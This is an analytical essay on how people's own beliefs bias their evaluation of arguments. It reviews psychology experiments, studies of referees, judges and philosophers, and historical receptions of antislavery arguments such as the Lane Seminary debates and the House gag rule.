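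Belief appeared to raise or lower the ratings of good and bad arguments by similar amounts. In the 2024 study, for example, participants distinguished good arguments from bad about equally well whichever side they were on. This resembles the results for syllogisms, where belief mostly changes how ready people are to accept an argument. But the finding depends on the statistical method. In a 2023 conference abstract, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann report a signal detection analysis of similar ratings in which people with stronger beliefs about an argument were better at telling good from bad.

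### Judging only whether a reason is relevant

Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, asked American students whether the reason in a one-sentence argument supported its claim, a narrower question that leaves less room for legitimate disagreement. They call an argument "sound" if its reason is relevant, a much weaker requirement than soundness in logic. One of their unsound arguments was that television violence doesn't cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males.

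Days or weeks earlier, the students had said whether they believed that spanking is effective and that television violence causes real violence. Each then judged 40 arguments on these topics, half on each side, along with 20 on other subjects. Wolfe and Kurby repeated the experiment three times, with 40, 118 and 173 students. Every time, students were more willing to accept a reason when they believed the claim, whether or not the reason was relevant. Their beliefs had no detectable effect on how well they distinguished relevant reasons from irrelevant ones.

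The second experiment included students without a firm opinion, who resemble the agnostics some philosophers would like to consult about whether an argument is good. These students were no better than the others at telling relevant from irrelevant reasons. An agnostic may still be useful for comparing the two sides, because students were readier to accept an argument the more they believed its claim, and somebody in the middle should treat the sides more evenly.

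Even relevance can depend on what a reader believes. One supposedly relevant reason against spanking was that families who spank young children spank them just as often when they are older. Someone who believes in spanking might reply that the children would have behaved even worse without it. Wolfe and Kurby also used different reasons on each side, so their arguments weren't matched as closely as the reordered sentences in Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment.

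### The Argument Evaluation Test

These experiments describe groups. Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the Argument Evaluation Test in 1997 to measure how well an individual sets opinions aside. In each item, somebody argues for a position, a critic objects, and the first person replies. The test-taker rates the quality of the reply. Stanovich and West chose strong and weak replies by their own judgement, then had eight philosophy experts rate them. Stanovich and West also collected the test-takers' opinions on 23 topics.

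They then used regression, which estimates how much each of several things contributes to a result. In simplified form, the equation for one person is:

rating = *a* + *q* × experts' rating + *b* × own agreement with the position

The constant *a* measures how generously the person rates replies overall. The weight *q* measures how closely the person's ratings follow the experts', and *b* measures how much the person's own opinion adds after accounting for the experts' ratings. Suppose a rater, Maria, has a *q* of 0.5 and a *b* of 0.1. If the experts rate one reply two points above another, she will tend to rate it one point higher. If she agrees with one position two points more than another, she will tend to rate the reply defending it 0.2 points higher.

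According to Deans-Browne and colleagues, test-takers' beliefs predicted their ratings more strongly than the quality of the arguments did. Wolfe and Kurby explain that people who followed the experts more closely also tended to rely less on their own beliefs. The test therefore gives some reason to think that some people are more skilled at setting their opinions aside. But it relies on the experts having set aside their own opinions, which nobody can check from the equation.

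### The Moral Competence Test

Georg Lind, a psychologist at the University of Konstanz, first developed a test of this kind of judgment in 1976. According to the reference page *Moral Competence Test (MCT)*, it consists of two stories in which someone makes a difficult moral decision. Test-takers say whether they agree with each decision, then rate six arguments for it and six against. Lind thought most people find it very difficult, if not impossible, to rate such arguments by their moral quality instead of by whether they agree with them.

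His standard of quality comes from Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who divided moral development into six stages. People at the earliest stage appeal to punishment, those at a middle stage to other people's approval, and those at the last stage to universal principles. Each stage supplies four of the 24 arguments, one on each side of each story.

The C-score is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that the stages account for. If *r* is a single rating, *m* the average of all 24 ratings and *s* the average for the four arguments of one stage, then:

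C = 100 × [4 × sum of (*s* − *m*)² over the 6 stages] ÷ [sum of (*r* − *m*)² over the 24 arguments]

A person scores 100 if their ratings depend only on an argument's stage, and 0 if their average rating is the same for every stage. The table shows a reduced version with one story, three stages and three invented people who all agree with the decision. This version has two arguments per stage, so the 4 in the formula becomes a 2.

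| Argument | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, for the decision | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Punishment, against | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Approval, for | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Approval, against | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Principle, for | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Principle, against | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **C-score** | **73** | **14** | **0** |

Anna's averages for the three stages are −2, 0 and 2, and her overall average is 0. The top of the fraction is 2 × (4 + 0 + 4) = 16. Her squared ratings add up to 22, so her score is 100 × 16 ÷ 22, or about 73. Ben also likes principled arguments, but he mostly rewards his own side, so he scores 14.

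The standard is flawed because it can give a low score to someone who treats both sides equally. Suppose Clara rates each argument by whether its factual claims are accurate. Unlike Anna and Ben, she gives both sides the same average, but she scores 0 because accuracy has nothing to do with Kohlberg's stages. Someone who judged arguments by how much care they showed for the particular people in the story might do badly for the same reason. The psychologist Carol Gilligan criticised Kohlberg for undervaluing that kind of care.

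Lind's C-score does avoid the cruder bias of rewarding people for preferring the higher stages. Someone who consistently favoured appeals to punishment could score 100. Lind (2021), in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires*, criticises Kohlberg for later scoring people's answers by external standards, and quotes Kohlberg's admission that he needed a philosophical rationale for calling a higher stage better. Lind wanted to measure whether people follow their own principles, but his test can't detect the one Clara follows.

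People who rate arguments consistently may also not be rating them fairly. Donald Biggs and Robert Colesante gave the test to 772 people in two American samples. After controlling for which stages people preferred, they found that people with higher C-scores were more dogmatic and had less democratic attitudes. Some of these people may have scored higher because they rigidly favoured one kind of argument.

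### Intelligence and open-mindedness

In their third experiment, Wolfe and Kurby gave students 18 reasoning questions from the admissions test for American law schools. Students who scored higher were better at telling relevant reasons from irrelevant ones, but they were no less inclined to accept arguments for claims they believed, apart from a hint of a difference in one of four comparisons.

In other research, more intelligent university students also favoured their own side as much as the rest did when rating arguments about abortion that experts considered roughly equal in quality. More intelligent people do show less belief bias on syllogisms. The instructions may explain the difference, since researchers who use syllogisms usually tell people explicitly to ignore what they know about the world, while those who ask for ratings of everyday arguments often don't. More intelligent people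 may be better at putting their opinions aside when told to, but no quicker to see that they should without being told.

Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to consider other opinions, look at evidence against one's own and put off reaching a conclusion. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reports that people who score high evaluate arguments better, even after researchers control for intelligence. But the scores don't predict who avoids myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox, because avoiding myside bias is almost exactly what the questionnaire should measure.

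Part of the problem may be that the questions are too easy to agree with. One item is about whether people should always revise their beliefs in response to new evidence. Someone may agree while thinking about which supermarket is better, but would hesitate if asked about their vote in the last presidential election. Stanovich and Toplak raise this point to explain why religious people score low, but it could also explain why people who call themselves open-minded still favour their own side on abortion.

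### Separating motive from prior belief

A reader may give an argument a low mark because she thinks its conclusion is false, or because she wants it to be false. In the best-known experiment on biased evaluation, in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing, was better at finding flaws in the other, and ended up surer of its original view. The results can't be used to separate the two reasons for a low mark, because the supporters presumably both believed in deterrence and hoped it was real.

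Later researchers haven't always found that people who rate arguments in a biased way become more extreme in their opinions. The cognitive scientist Seana Coulson and her co-workers gave people one-sided or mixed sets of arguments on social and political topics. Participants rated the arguments in line with their existing beliefs, but their opinions did not move further apart afterwards.

Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015), in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, tried to isolate the motive by finding hypotheses that were equally hard to believe but differed in offensiveness. Forty Dutch students rated 18 statements for credibility and offensiveness. The offensive statements included the claim that men are more successful than women because they have more motivation and greater mental capacities, and the neutral ones included the claim that eating pizza every day protects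 people from flu. Another 101 people then read six invented scientific reports, three supporting offensive hypotheses and three supporting neutral ones.

These people rated the offensive reports lower on all five questions, which covered whether the report was plausible, convincing, well conducted, worth funding and strong evidence for its conclusion. The differences were small. For example, the average for "well conducted" on a five-point scale was 3.36 for offensive reports and 3.76 for neutral ones.

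The control for prior belief was imperfect. The Dutch students found one neutral hypothesis, that regular breakfasts help people keep a healthy weight, far more credible than the rest, at 3.85 out of 5. This raised the average credibility of the three neutral hypotheses to 2.41, compared with 1.65 for the three offensive ones. Also, the people who rated the reports never said how credible they found the hypotheses.

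In a second study, Colombo and colleagues had 141 students rate similar reports and promised half of them extra money for matching the ratings of experts, who didn't exist. The money didn't reduce the effect of offensiveness, but the effect was already small. Offensive reports got reliably lower ratings only for plausibility, which prior belief should influence. The students promised money rated the evidence in offensive reports slightly higher than in neutral ones (2.61 and 2.41). Together, the two studies suggest that moral offence may lower ratings a little, but they don't establish it. Colombo and colleagues propose a better test, in which everyone rates the credibility of the same neutral hypothesis and the researchers then tell only half of them about a morally troubling association.

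Kari Edwards and Edward Smith, in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, came up with more refutations of them and judged them weaker. This is direct evidence that people scrutinize arguments selectively, but not that they are motivated to reject them, because a surprising conclusion deserves more checking even when the reader doesn't mind whether it is true. Edwards and Smith also found that emotional conviction affected the bias, which is easier to explain by motive than by surprise.

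However, the evidence on time is mixed. Wolfe and Kurby cite two earlier experiments in which agreement rarely predicted how long people took over an argument. In *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2024), 249 British people labelled 48 short arguments strong or weak while a program tracked their mouse movements. The researchers wrote each argument to pass or fail standard critical questions, such as whether an authority is an expert in the right field. Participants made more mistakes when an argument's strength conflicted with their own opinion, but in those cases correct answers took about as long as mistakes and involved as much hesitation. This result is encouraging for anyone who marks arguments quickly, although 23% of the responses came within a second, which is hardly enough time to read the argument.

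People may also favour one-sided arguments because of what they think good reasoning looks like. Baron (1995), in *Myside bias in thinking about abortion*, asked students to evaluate notes on the morality of early abortion that other students had supposedly made for a class discussion. Most preferred notes with all the arguments on one side to notes that covered both, even when the one-sided notes opposed their own view. They seem to have thought that a good thinker picks a side and defends it, since neither a wish to protect their opinion nor a belief that the other side was wrong would explain that preference. Students who preferred one-sided notes also tended to write them.

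Baron's finding suggests an easier remedy than most of the other findings do. Markers with this idea of good reasoning can learn a different one, and a rubric could explicitly include marks for addressing objections. Changing the rubric would probably not be enough for markers who are offended by an essay's conclusion.

### When everyone shares the view

Deans-Browne and Singmann measured how belief affected the ratings by comparing people who thought a claim true with people who thought it false. They chose disputed claims so that they would have plenty of both. They could not have calculated this effect for a claim that every participant called extremely true, because belief in it would not have varied.

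The reordered sentences from their third experiment could still be used to detect whether a conclusion affects ratings. If white Southerners in 1850 and Americans today read the same mixture of sentences for and against slavery, ending with either "so slavery is acceptable" or "so slavery is wrong", the Southerners would presumably prefer the first version and today's readers the second. This would show that the conclusion affected both groups' ratings, or at least that each group weighed the sentences to suit its own conclusion, but not that today's readers weighed them better.

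The Argument Evaluation Test doesn't need people who disagree, because it compares one person's beliefs across many topics, but it does need experts. If eight philosophers in 1850 had accepted slavery, they would probably have given high marks to replies that defended it. A test-taker who shared their prejudice would then have got a high *q* for agreeing with them, and little of the prejudice would have shown up in *b*, while an abolitionist would have looked like a poor judge who let opinion interfere.

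Stanovich and Toplak describe a similar problem with their own questionnaire. Religious people found it harder to agree with the items about revising one's beliefs, because they were likely to think of their faith, while secular people could think of something trivial. The psychologists who wrote the items were all secular and didn't notice the problem for years. They became suspicious when other researchers, using shorter questionnaires with a higher proportion of these items, reported startlingly strong links between religion and closed-mindedness. Stanovich and Toplak admit that they would have noticed sooner if secular people had scored badly. They were able to find the mistake only because many respondents were religious.

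## Studies of professional evaluators: referees, teachers and judges

Psychologists who research bias wrote that questionnaire, and they missed the bias in it for years. Journal referees, teachers and judges also assess other people's reasoning as part of their work, and their professions expect them to be impartial. To test whether they are, researchers have mostly used the same method as with lay raters, giving different professionals the same piece of work with its conclusion or its politics changed. Most of these pieces were scientific reports or legal problems and few were moral arguments, so the results are only indirect evidence about how professionals judge moral arguments.

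### Referees

Ditto (2015), in *Political Bias is Tenacious*, points out that some of the earliest experiments on biased evaluation tested psychology researchers. In 1975, Stephen Abramowitz, Beverly Gomes and Christine Abramowitz asked psychologists to review a manuscript comparing the mental health of student protesters with that of other students. One version reported that the protesters were healthier, and the other that they were less healthy. The more liberal psychologists thought the manuscript more publishable when it found the protesters healthier. The less liberal ones rated both versions about the same. But "less liberal" psychologists in 1975 may have been moderates who didn't much care about student protests, so the result doesn't show that conservatives are fairer referees.

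In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney picked a topic on which he could guess the referees' opinions. Behaviourist psychologists often recommended rewarding children for schoolwork, and critics had begun to argue that children lose interest once the rewards stop. Mahoney invented an experiment in which preschool children won toys for doing puzzles. He sent a manuscript describing it to 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist journal and got 67 reviews back. One group saw a graph on which the rewarded children did well after the rewards had ended. Another group saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the rewarded children did badly. A third group saw no results at all. The reviewers gave ratings from 0 to 6.

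| | Results favour behaviourism | Results count against it | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Data presentation | 4.3 | 2.6 | – |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Noticed an error in the method | 25% | 71% | 36% |

The methods section was the same in every version. The gaps in the methodology and recommendation rows are each about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large, but the groups were so small that the true gaps could be much smaller.

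The last row of the table concerns an unintended mistake in Mahoney's manuscript, which said that eight children were divided into groups of three. Only 3 of the 12 referees who liked the results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who didn't. This difference suggests selective scrutiny, but the pattern reversed in two other groups, who read ambiguous results followed by a discussion that interpreted them either for or against behaviourism. In these groups, 7 of 13 referees noticed the mistake when the discussion supported their view, and 4 of 14 did when it opposed their view. The reversal may be due to chance because the groups are small, but the first comparison calls for caution for the same reason.

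Mahoney had no referees from the other side, so his results have a more innocent explanation. A behaviourist with years of evidence that rewards work might suspect a hidden mistake in a study that found the opposite. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, accepts part of this defence, because a reader's prior belief may properly affect how probable the hypothesis seems after reading the study. But it is harder to see why one group of referees should rate a written procedure 4.2 and another group rate the same procedure 2.4.

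In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) gave 297 advanced science students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then had them judge studies on those issues. The students rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs more highly, especially when those beliefs were strong. Motivated reasoning is an unlikely cause, because the students had no career or political identity invested in the fictitious issues.

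Koehler then wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics about extrasensory perception. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (ersby, 2013) reports that 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, or roughly 74 and 39 people. Each assessed a made-up telepathy experiment, which was either well or badly designed and either did or didn't find telepathy. Both groups preferred results they agreed with. The sceptics did so more, though the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. In their written comments, the sceptics criticised the well-designed experiment less than the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. So the sceptics could apparently tell good methods from bad, even though their beliefs also affected their scores.

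*Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023) found that graduate students and faculty recognised weak experimental results that undergraduates missed, but that the scientists' evaluations also depended more on whether they believed the hypothesis. Knowing more doesn't seem to help lay people either. *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2018) found no link between students' knowledge of a topic and how far they favoured their own side.

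Referees may also prefer a study that finds an effect to one that finds none, whatever they believe about its topic. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a clinical trial. Reviewers of the version that found no difference between treatments reported more errors and gave the methods lower scores. But Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* reports that a later preregistered experiment found only a modest preference for significant results, smaller than earlier studies of this kind had generally found. Mahoney's gap of 0.8 standard deviations is therefore probably towards the high end of what to expect.

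### Ethics boards

In 1985, Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin sent invented research proposals to about 150 university ethics boards, which decide whether studies treat their participants acceptably. The proposals treated participants the same way but had different aims. Some set out to study discrimination against minorities, some "reverse discrimination" against white people, and some less sensitive subjects. The boards were about twice as likely to reject the politically sensitive proposals as the others, and they approved proposals on reverse discrimination less often than those on discrimination against minorities. Kitterman (2015) reports that Ceci, thirty years later, thought such biases were often political.

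American federal rules already told ethics boards not to count the possible long-range effects of research findings, including effects on public policy, among a study's risks. Many boards nevertheless cited the political impact of the findings when they had to explain a rejection. The rules weaken the defense that the boards were right to consider harm to people who never took part in the research.

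### Teachers

In a 2015 grading experiment, the political scientists Paul Musgrave and Mark Rom found no evidence that political science instructors favoured students who shared their politics. They were testing a frequent complaint from students, that teachers mark down opinions they disagree with.

This is encouraging, but it concerns the student's party rather than the essay's conclusion. A conservative and a liberal can write nearly identical answers about how a bill becomes law, and even an instructor who dislikes one of the parties has little to object to in either answer. In an essay arguing that abortion is murder, or that it is harmless, the marker sees the writer's opinion directly. Testing how markers treat such essays would require matched pairs of moral essays.

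### Judges and lawyers

The most favourable evidence about professionals comes from the law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to rule on two invented cases.

In the first case, people had left 400 large reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, where the law forbade depositing "junk" or "debris". Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for migrants crossing the border illegally. The rest read that they were construction workers who were building a border fence and meant to drink the water themselves. In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre and said he hadn't known that this was illegal. Depending on the version, the centre gave out free information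 on birth control and abortion services or counselled women on alternatives to abortion. In each case, the participants had to interpret an ambiguous statute, and the identity of the people involved was legally irrelevant.

Kahan and colleagues also asked four questions about values, such as whether society would be better off with a more equal distribution of wealth. Among members of the public who favoured social hierarchy and individual self-reliance, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the fence builders. Among those with the opposite values, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the fence builders.

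The next table combines the two cases and shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when that ruling suited their values than when it went against them.

| Group | Effect of values (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges' figure is slightly negative, so if anything they leaned against their own values, but the margin of error leaves room for a small bias. Kahan and colleagues calculate that the judges' results are 20 times as probable with no bias as with a bias of 10 points, but only 2.7 times as probable with no bias as with a bias of 5 points. The law students' results are consistent both with no bias and with as much bias as the public had.

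Kahan and colleagues explain the results with what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". On this account, people learn through years of legal work to see which features of a case matter. Most of the lawyers and judges agreed on the answers. In the case about the leak, between 82% and 95% of the lawyers found a violation, whichever centre the officer had helped and whichever of the two opposed sets of values they held. Values can make little difference when nearly everyone sees the same answer, so two such cases don't show how judges behave when the law leaves them evenly split.

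The same judges and lawyers also rated the seriousness of various risks, including global warming and legal marijuana, and they divided according to their values, as the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training protects people from bias only when they are reasoning about law. That may be right, but the risk ratings are weaker evidence of bias than the rulings are, because people can disagree about how dangerous global warming is without having judged any argument unfairly.

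An earlier study by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues discuss, comes closer to moral argument. Redding and Reppucci asked judges and law students about capital punishment. The students' rulings on whether a court should admit evidence on deterrence followed their politics, but the judges' did not. Both groups' rulings on whether the death penalty was constitutional followed their politics.

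Kahan and colleagues don't count the second result as bias. They argue that the constitutional question itself calls for a moral judgement, so judges with different moral views will properly reach different answers. This seems a reasonable account of what judges are for, but it implies that their impartiality wouldn't extend to marking moral arguments. Someone deciding whether line 3 of the antislavery argument is reasonable to believe has to make a moral judgement, as the judges ruling on the death penalty did.

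### Professional philosophers

Philosophers have more practice than judges at assessing moral premises. To test how stable philosophers' assessments are, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran a study in 2012 that asked professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics about familiar puzzles. These included two ways to save five people from a runaway trolley, by pushing a man in front of it or by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill someone else. The order of the puzzles influenced the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

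Their second study, published in 2015, also varied the wording. If a disease threatens 600 people, a programme that saves 200 is the same as one under which 400 die, but people tend to prefer the first description. The philosophers were no less susceptible to this than other academics. Making them wait and think about different ways to describe the case didn't help. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand.

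Moral arguments often depend on a principle such as "it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect". If a philosopher's view of that principle depends on which example came first, the mark they would give the argument presumably does too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't test this, since they didn't ask anyone to mark an argument. The order effect they found is also different from a bias towards one's own opinion.

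The evidence on political bias in philosophy comes from surveys. In 2020, Uwe Peters, Nathan Honeycutt, Andreas De Block and Lee Jussim published a survey of 794 people in the field, of whom 75% leaned left, 14% leaned right and 11% were moderates. People across the spectrum said they had experienced hostility over their politics. About half thought that discriminating against colleagues for their ideology was unjustified, but a significant minority said they would be willing to.

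Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers had earlier surveyed social psychologists, and The Washington Times (2012) reports that the more liberal ones were generally more willing to discriminate against conservatives. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied that people can be expected to reject papers that seem ideologically biased in any direction. The National Association of Scholars' *Study Finds Conservative Professors Are Justified in Fears of Discrimination* concedes that Inbar and Lammers asked only what people thought they would do, and didn't ask about discrimination against liberals. Peters and his co-authors asked about both directions but also relied on self-reports. Philosophers' stated willingness to reject an opponent's paper may not match how fairly they would referee it.

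### Criteria, reasons and feedback

Nobody in these studies randomly assigned professionals to work with or without clear criteria, so the professions can only be compared as they are. Settled criteria are the best-supported explanation for the differences between them. Kahan's lawyers and judges largely agreed on the right answers, and their values made little difference. Mahoney's referees had written evaluation criteria from their journal, but their agreement about the quality of the method was 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Written criteria apparently aren't enough unless they are also settled in practice. Redding and Reppucci's study is particularly useful because the same judges did both tasks, and their politics affected only the one that required a moral judgement. Jurors may behave similarly, since MacCoun describes evidence that their personal sentiments influence verdicts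 most when the evidence in a trial is ambiguous.

The evidence that having to give reasons reduces bias is much weaker. Referees and ethics boards routinely explain their decisions, and both were still biased. In Kahan's experiment, lawyers resisted bias about as well as judges, although only judges have to justify rulings. The ethics boards' written reasons did make their bias easier to see, which helps whoever reviews their decisions.

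Feedback plausibly helps evaluators, but these studies hardly test whether it does. Lawyers find out when a court rejects their reading of a statute. Referees seldom learn how their opinions compare with anyone else's. The referees in Mahoney's study expected their recommendations to agree at a level of 0.72, but the actual level was 0.30. Philosophers get plenty of objections from colleagues, but no later event shows them whether their judgment about the trolley problem was right.

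Even settled criteria may contain the prevailing consensus. Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, opposed slavery, but in 1851 his court refused to free Thomas Sims, who had escaped slavery in Georgia, because federal law required his return. In an experiment like Kahan's, Shaw would have looked unbiased, since a judge who approved of slavery would have given the same ruling.

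## Historical records of how dissenting moral arguments were received

Shaw's contemporaries left letters, pamphlets and records of votes that show how people received arguments against moral views nearly everyone around them shared. Experiments rarely test how people receive such arguments. However, the historical records have no control group, and people with a side to defend wrote most of them.

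American slavery in the 1830s is an imperfect example of a consensus, because many white Northerners disliked it. But most of them agreed with slaveholders that abolishing it immediately would be reckless, so immediate abolition was the dissenting view. An argument for a dissenting view can fail because people consider it and rate it poorly, or because they refuse to consider it.

### Eighteen evenings at Lane Seminary

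Lane Seminary trained Presbyterian ministers in Cincinnati, across the Ohio River from slaveholding Kentucky. In February 1834 its students began a series of public debates on whether the slave states had a duty to abolish slavery immediately, and whether Christians should support the American Colonization Society, which sent free Black Americans to Africa. The student Theodore Weld led the debates, which took eighteen evenings, nine for each question, according to Thomas's biography *Theodore Weld* (1950). Everyone voted for immediate abolition except four or five undecided students, and the students rejected colonization almost unanimously.

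In *Letter from Weld, Lane Seminary, March 18, 1834*, Weld wrote that the seminary had no immediate abolitionists eight months earlier. Eighteen of the participants came from slaveholding families. It sounds like good arguments overcame a consensus in eighteen evenings.

The debates probably did less to persuade the students than this suggests. *Lyman Beecher's Version of Events* quotes Weld recalling that he and his allies had each picked a fellow student to win over in private. By the time of the public debate, they "knew pretty well where we stood". Nobody defended slavery, so the students hardly heard both sides. Years later, one convert, formerly a firm colonizationist, remembered nothing of the debates except Weld, who was famous as a gripping speaker.

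Still, the speakers gave the students a good deal of evidence. Several described the slavery they had seen in Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana. Slave traders had taken James Bradley from Africa as a child, and he had bought his own freedom. He answered the claim that freed people couldn't support themselves by pointing out that enslaved people already supported themselves and their masters' families. A listener could recognize this as a strong argument without first agreeing that slavery was a sin.

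The Lane students' vote recorded which conclusion they accepted, not how good they thought the arguments were. A student who thought the case for immediate abolition was well argued but mistaken had no way to express that opinion in the vote. Some debating societies did vote on the arguments. At Augusta College in Kentucky, according to Gollar (2007), members voted after each debate on which side had the better argument, though the debaters' skill may sometimes have swayed them.

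Before the debates at Lane Seminary, the faculty advised the students to wait. In *Statement of the Faculty Concerning the Late Difficulties in the Lane Seminary*, Lyman Beecher, the seminary's president, gives their reasons: the subject would distract students from their work and divide them, the public was sensitive about it, and the seminary had donors on both sides. None of these reasons concerned whether the slave states had a duty to abolish slavery, and the people who ran the seminary did not evaluate the students' arguments. Beecher seems to have thought the students were largely right. Thomas reports that Beecher later told them their designs were good but too far ahead of public opinion.

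That autumn the trustees went further. They ordered the students to disband their antislavery society and restricted their meetings and speeches, on the principle that no seminary should take sides where "able men, and pious christians differ". Fifty-one students signed a statement explaining why they were leaving, which appeared in The Liberator's *Defence of the Students*. They replied that able and pious men also differed over camp meetings and whether ministers should read their sermons, and added that at least 21 of the 25 trustees supported colonization.

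The trustees also disbanded the student colonization society. But colonization had the support of the seminary's president and, by the students' account, of the whole region, so it did not need a student society.

Critics outside the seminary attacked the students themselves. The magazine editor James Hall called them minors at school who should not examine slavery until they could vote. Weld answered in *Letter to James Hall* that thirty of the theological students were over twenty-six. This refuted the factual claim, though the students' ages had no bearing on the quality of their arguments.

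### The gag rule in the House of Representatives

In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society decided to flood Congress with petitions, mainly against slavery in the District of Columbia, which Congress had the power to govern. The House had traditionally sent controversial petitions to a committee, printed them and then ignored them. Jenkins and Stewart (2003), in *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics*, describe how James Henry Hammond of South Carolina instead moved that the House refuse to receive one such petition, calling the people behind them "ignorant fanatics".

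The House instead sent the petitions to a select committee under Henry Pinckney, also of South Carolina. It told the committee to conclude that Congress had no authority over slavery in the states, and that interfering with slavery in the District of Columbia would be unwise and a breach of public faith. A newspaper of the time printed these instructions under the heading *Slavery in the District of Columbia*. *Speech of Mr. Manning, of South Carolina* defended the plan.

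The committee did give reasons. In *Mr. Pinckney's Report*, Pinckney argued that Maryland and Virginia had been slave states when they gave up the land for the District, and that they still surrounded it. *Report of the Select Committee upon the Subject of Slavery* adds that a free District would cause problems for their slaveholding counties. These reasons bear on whether Congress should act, and a petitioner could have learned something from them. But they don't address whether slavery is wrong, and the committee would have had to reach the same verdict even if the petitions had been unanswerable.

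It also recommended what became known as the gag rule, with the stated aim of "restoring tranquility to the public mind". According to the National Constitution Center's *The Gag Rules (1835-1840)*, former president John Quincy Adams, then a Massachusetts congressman, protested during the vote that the rule violated the Constitution. Other members shouted "Order!" Later versions of the rule were stricter, as the votes reported by Jenkins and Stewart show.

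| Date | What the House decided about antislavery petitions | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1836 | To set them aside without printing them or sending them to a committee | 117–68 |
| January 1837 | To renew the same rule | 129–69 |
| December 1837 | To extend the rule to slavery in the territories | 122–74 |
| December 1838 | To renew the rule, now on the ground that slavery was a matter for the states | 126–78 |
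| January 1840 | To stop receiving them | 114–108 |
| December 1844 | To repeal the rule | 108–80 |

In February 1837, after Adams raised a petition that appeared to come from enslaved people, the House voted that slaves had no right to petition it, and so refused to hear from the people who knew slavery most directly.

Jenkins and Stewart (2019), in *Causal inference and American political development*, argue that the House repealed the gag rule because of pressure from voters, not because it had come to think better of the antislavery arguments. Opponents of the gag had persuaded white Northerners that it violated their own right to petition, and many northern Democrats gave in. Few individual congressmen seem to have changed their minds. Of the 188 who voted on repeal in 1844, only ten had voted on the first gag in 1836, and nine of those took the same side both times.

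Some legislators explicitly declined to judge the arguments. In February 1836, a committee of the Rhode Island General Assembly wrote in its *Report of Select Committee* that it did not feel called upon to reason "in any way" about the "justice or injustice" of slavery.

### A slaveholder answers Thomas Clarkson

Hammond eventually answered the abolitionists. Thomas Clarkson, who had campaigned against the British slave trade since the 1780s, wrote a circular to American Christians, and Hammond replied in 1845 with two long public letters. The table groups some of his objections by the part of the antislavery argument they dispute.

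| Antislavery claim | Hammond's objection | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slave traders took Africans by force, so their owners have no right to them | Owners now hold them by inheritance and purchase, as English landowners hold land | Validity |
| Nobody can hold property in another person | People can, because they always have, all over the world | A premise |
| All men are born equal | This is "ridiculously absurd" | A premise |
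| Slavery is a sin | God commanded it through Moses, and Christ approved it through his apostles | The conclusion, with a counterargument |
| Slaveholders should free their slaves | They would lose about two thousand million dollars in slaves and land | The conclusion, by its cost |

In the most interesting objection, the one about inheritance, Hammond was right that a theft long ago doesn't automatically cancel a present owner's title. Under that rule, many English landowners would have lost their estates. But the comparison with land assumes that a person can be property, which was the point in dispute.

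Hammond's answer on that point is poor. "Nobody can hold property in another person" means that nobody has the right to, and he replied that people do it. He would presumably have noticed the mistake if an abolitionist had argued that slaves have the right to run away because many of them have done so.

The objection about money does not bear on whether slavery is wrong. Hammond even asked Clarkson to suppose that all Southerners shared Clarkson's view of slavery, and doubted that they would then give up so much wealth. He may have been right, and his doubt also suggests that he didn't think the quality of Clarkson's arguments would make much difference.

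At least one of Hammond's factual claims was dishonest. He told Clarkson that abolitionists grossly exaggerated how often white men had sex with enslaved women, but his private papers show that he had sexually exploited enslaved women. A careful reader of the letters in 1845 could have found the mistake about property but could not have known about this exploitation.

### Mill on opinions rooted in feeling

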